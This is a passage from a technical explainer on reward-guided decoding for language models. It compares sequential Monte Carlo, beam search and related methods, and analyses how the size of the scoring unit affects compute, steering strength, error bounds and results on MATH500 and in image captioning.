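| Self-step rejection | Step of up to 2,048 tokens | Gate trained into the base model | Accept or redraw | None after acceptance | Training, then 1.2 to 1.4 times the tokens of one answer |
| Beam search | Reasoning step | PRM | Several highest scores | None | N calls per step |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Reasoning step | PRM, on finished continuations | Average score plus a bonus for few visits | Later visits revise the average | One continuation per visit |
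| Sequential Monte Carlo with checks | Token or line of code | Hand-written programs | Resampling | Ratio rule | One check per particle per unit |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Token | Twist function | Resampling | Ratio rule | Training, then one pass per particle per token |
| Particle filtering with a PRM | Reasoning step | PRM | Resampling | None, though low scorers sometimes survive | N calls per step |
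| Sequential Monte Carlo with rollouts | 64 or 512 tokens | PRM or unit tests | Resampling | Redraws some low-reward duplicates | One call per particle per block, plus rollouts |
| VGB | Token or larger unit | Estimate of the prefix value | Random moves forwards and back | Deletes the latest unit | Many moves, one after another |

The ratio rule cancels scoring errors only if some of the underrated prefixes survive. VGB does not need them to survive, because it can go back and generate different text. However, Golowich and colleagues point out that VGB is slower. Its running time grows at least as fast as the square of the number of units, while the running time of sequential Monte Carlo with parallel particles grows in proportion to that number.

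### Counting the calls

Suppose 16 particles each write 3,072 tokens, the limit in the experiments with rollouts, and the reward model scores every particle once per unit.

| Action unit | Scorings per particle | Reward calls | Tokens read if every call starts from the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 3,072 | 49,152 | 75.5 million |
| 64 tokens | 48 | 768 | 1.2 million |
| 512 tokens | 6 | 96 | 172,000 |
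| Whole answer | 1 | 16 | 49,152 |

The last column applies to a reward model that reprocesses the whole prefix at every call. A left-to-right model that stores its earlier results, as RAD's does, processes each token once, so the total is 49,152 tokens whatever the unit. Short units therefore require less computation than you would expect from the number of calls, but the program still has to stop generating 3,072 times instead of six and copy the stored results whenever it copies a particle.

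When a single unit spans the whole answer, every particle is finished before the first scoring. The ratio rule then weights each particle by its reward divided by a constant, so the method draws N answers independently and picks among them in proportion to reward. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* notes the same result for sequential Monte Carlo without resampling. Blockwise selection has a similar limiting case. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), a block can range from one token to a full response, and using full-response blocks gives a version of best-of-K.

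### Shorter units can mean stronger steering

Under the ratio rule, the unit affects how well a small population approximates the tilted target, but not the target itself. Under other rules, the final distribution also depends on the unit. For example, if each resampling weights particles in direct proportion to their scores, every additional scoring multiplies another factor into the final distribution. In the earlier example, where one solution always scores 0.9 and the other 0.8, the first solution's weight relative to the second grows over 3,072 tokens by a factor of 2.0 with blocks of 512 tokens and by a factor of 285 with blocks of 64.

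In their theory, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues define a block's reward as the product of its tokens' rewards, which keeps the target the same for every block length. But a block of 512 tokens then needs 512 rewards, so longer blocks don't reduce the number of reward calls. Scoring only at the end of each block requires fewer calls but changes the target.

Picking the best of K blocks has the same side effect. The bound on its divergence from the base model is proportional to the number of blocks, so with K = 4 it is 3.8 for six blocks and 30.5 for 48. An experiment that compares block lengths under either rule therefore also varies the strength of steering.

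### Block length in the error bound

Long units take more attempts to get right, which the call counts leave out. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a monkey typing at random until it produces Shakespeare. A six-letter word takes about 26 × 6 = 156 keystrokes if a perfect checker approves each letter, but about 26⁶, or 309 million, attempts if the checker sees only complete words.

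The error bound for sequential Monte Carlo contains both effects. With a perfect scorer, it is the number of units times $\sqrt{C/N}$, where $C$ is the action-level coverage. Suppose an answer has $M$ tokens and any token can be up to $c$ times likelier under the target than under the base model. A block of $B$ tokens can then be up to $c^B$ times likelier, and there are $M/B$ blocks, so

$$\text{error} \le \frac{M}{B}\sqrt{\frac{c^{B}}{N}}.$$

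Longer blocks reduce the first factor, because fewer rounds of resampling add error. They increase the second factor exponentially, because the base model becomes less likely to write a good block by chance. The logarithm of the bound contains $-\log B + \tfrac{1}{2}B\log c$, which is smallest at $B = 2/\log c$. For $c = 1.1$ and 512 tokens, the minimum is near $B = 21$.

| Block length | Blocks | Coverage, at most | Bound, times √N | Particles for an error of 0.1 |
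|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 1.1 | 537 | 28.8 million |
| 16 | 32 | 4.6 | 69 | 471,000 |
| 21 | about 24 | 7.4 | 66 | 440,000 |
| 64 | 8 | 446 | 169 | 2.9 million |

This calculation minimises a worst-case bound and is not a recommendation to use blocks of 21 tokens. The particle counts are far larger than anyone uses, and the value of $c$ is only an example. The minimum is at about 201 tokens when $c = 1.01$ and about five when $c = 1.5$.

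The best block length also depends on what one counts. The number of reward calls is the number of particles times the number of blocks, and for a given error it is smallest with blocks of about 31 tokens. Zhu and Lu bound the running time of sequential Monte Carlo by the square of the number of units times $L^6$, where $L$ is the largest factor by which one unit can change the score. If $L$ grows like $c^B$, that bound is smallest with blocks of three or four tokens. With a perfect scorer, SMC-RS, the variant with rejection sampling inside each step, needs only one particle at any block length. But it accepts on average only one block in $c^B$, which is one in 4.6 for blocks of 16 tokens and one in 446 for blocks of 64, so it generates the least text with single tokens.

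A more serious weakness is that $c^B$ is only an upper bound. For 512 tokens it exceeds 10²¹, but if the base model solves a problem one time in five, no complete answer can be more than five times likelier under the target than under the base model. Treating the whole answer as one unit then gives a bound of √5, or about 2.2, compared with 66 for blocks of 21 tokens. By this measure, dividing the answer into such blocks is worthwhile only if the base model succeeds less than once in about 4,400 attempts. Sequential Monte Carlo beats best-of-N on much easier problems than that, so the bound is a poor guide to which unit works best.

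### Half-finished text

The arithmetic also holds only if a scorer works equally well wherever the text stops. If a correct solution contains "The total is 125" and the block ends after the first two digits, the scorer may give it a low score because "The total is 12" is wrong. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about image captions in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*. A fragment cut off mid-word can score below a less accurate one that ends cleanly, so their decoder scores only after full stops.

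Some methods generate text in fixed-length blocks but score it at natural boundaries. For mathematics, Quamar and colleagues doubled AdaSearch's block length to 64 tokens because 32-token blocks often ended mid-step. Their program searches for markers such as "Step 1)", inserts a special token after each step, and averages the PRM's scores at these tokens. Some base models don't write such markers, so the PRM has less to score.

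Using the reasoning step as the unit avoids most broken fragments, but steps vary in length. Many programs end a step at a blank line, so a step can be "Let x = 3" or a long paragraph. If four particles have steps of 20, 30, 40 and 300 tokens, the program can't resample until the longest is finished. Short steps may also contain little for the scorer to evaluate. Chen and colleagues found that over half of one PRM's score changes across two steps were below 1% of the score range. They conclude that scoring every step is redundant. However, a good scorer's output would also change little when a solution is going as expected, and scoring every step can still catch an occasional mistake even if most scores barely change.

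Particles extended in fixed blocks have the same length but can be at different stages of the reasoning. After 512 tokens, a terse solution may be finished while a wordy one is still setting up its equations. Exact prefix values would make the two comparable, because each value would be the probability that the solution eventually succeeds. But a real reward model may score the finished text higher merely because it looks complete, and resampling would then favour shorter solutions. This is why the Python particles described earlier advance by a full line.

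Long units can also make the weights harder to compute. If the proposal differs from the base model, the weight depends on the new unit's probability under both. The program can usually get these probabilities by multiplying token probabilities, as Markovic-Voronov and colleagues do in their Metropolis–Hastings step. But if the program redraws each step until it is well formed, the proposal's probability for a step is the base model's probability divided by the chance that a step from this prefix is well formed. That chance is unknown and varies by prefix, so leaving it out of the weights changes the target distribution.

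### Experiments that vary the unit

Few experiments change only the unit. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues used blocks of 512 tokens for mathematics and science because, they argue, a PRM needs a long stretch of reasoning to judge. For code, which they could test in smaller pieces, they used blocks of 64 tokens. They did not try both lengths on the same task.

Chen and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, with a beam search that calls the PRM only every $g$ steps.

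1. The PRM scores all the candidates, and the search keeps the best few.
2. Each survivor writes $g-1$ further steps without scoring or branching.
3. Each survivor then branches into several versions of the next step, and the cycle repeats.

With $g = 1$ this is ordinary beam search. A larger $g$ makes scoring less frequent and also reduces the amount of generated text, because the candidates from one survivor still differ in only one step, however long the interval. With four branches per survivor, the search generates four steps for every step of the answer when $g = 1$, but only two when $g = 3$. Chen and colleagues attribute most of their savings to the reduction in text rather than to the smaller number of PRM calls.

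The best interval depended on the models. On MATH500, the strongest generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did best with $g = 3$ when the budget was large. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, paired with a larger PRM, did best with $g = 2$ and got worse at $g = 4$. Llama-3.2-3B, which has no special math training, did best with scoring at every step ($g = 1$). At low budgets, $g = 1$ was often the safest choice for all three.

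Within MATH500, harder problems needed more frequent scoring. But on AIME, which is harder still, all three pairs of models tended to do better with longer intervals between scores at medium and large budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest that broader exploration helps more on AIME, or that the PRM's scores for individual steps are less reliable there.

They then chose $g$ separately for each difficulty level and budget, using 250 other problems. The table shows the results on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

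| | 64 candidates | 128 candidates | 256 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 87.6% | 87.4% | 87.2% |
| Beam search, $g = 1$ | 87.0% | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| DVTS | 89.2% | 89.7% | 89.5% |
| Beam search, tuned $g$ | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| Computation with tuned $g$, relative to $g = 1$ | 51% | 51% | 59% |

Halving the computation without losing accuracy is useful, but the gain in accuracy is less certain, since the lead over DVTS is two to five problems out of 500. Tuning by difficulty also requires knowing how hard a problem is, and users' questions don't come with the difficulty labels that MATH provides. Chen and colleagues also report that $g = 3$ peaked about four points above $g = 1$, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. Even when they chose the best interval for each difficulty level using the test problems, accuracy reached only 90.8%, 1.5 points above the best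 result for $g = 1$.

Calling the PRM less often can free compute for a better one. At large budgets, a 7-billion-parameter PRM called every two steps gave higher accuracy than a 1.5-billion-parameter one called at every step, but at small budgets it did worse. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) treats the choice as an optimisation problem, in which the best scoring frequency depends on the budget, the difficulty of the problem and the verifier's accuracy on single steps.

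The evidence for short units is clearer in image captioning. Mañas and colleagues sampled several candidate continuations from LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, and kept the one that their reward model rated least likely to mention objects missing from the picture. They varied how many sentences the model wrote between scorings. Choosing among five candidates after every sentence led to fewer invented objects than choosing among 30 complete captions. With 30 candidates per sentence, 4.5% of the objects mentioned were invented, compared with 15.1% for greedy decoding, but the captions also left out more of the objects that were there.

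Sentences suit this task because they can be selected one at a time. Suppose a caption has five sentences, each free of invented objects 40% of the time, independently, and the scorer is perfect. Choosing the best of five candidates for each sentence gives a clean caption 67% of the time. Best-of-30, which chooses among whole captions, succeeds only 27% of the time because all five sentences have to be clean in the same draft. The scorer can also judge each sentence as soon as it is written, since a sentence that mentions a dog is wrong if there is no dog in the picture, whatever the next sentence adds. A proof step is harder to judge immediately because its value depends much more on what follows.

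That difference may explain why two methods for long reasoning did better with longer units. Self-step rejection stopped helping when its steps were limited to 512 tokens, and value-guided search lost accuracy on AIME 2024 with blocks shorter than 4,096 tokens. The models in both cases often try an idea and then correct it, so a short piece of text may be a poor guide to whether the answer will be right.

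Block length sometimes hardly matters. *Improving Diffusion Language Model Decoding through Joint Search* (2026) generated 128-token answers with a search that ranks candidates by the model's own likelihood, and varied the block length from 1 to 128 tokens. Accuracy on MATH500 stayed within about 1.5 points of 26.5% for all lengths from 2 to 64. The two extremes did worse for reasons specific to diffusion models. With one-token blocks, the search cannot choose the order in which it fills in the text, and with a single block of 128 tokens, the model has to predict the whole answer at once.
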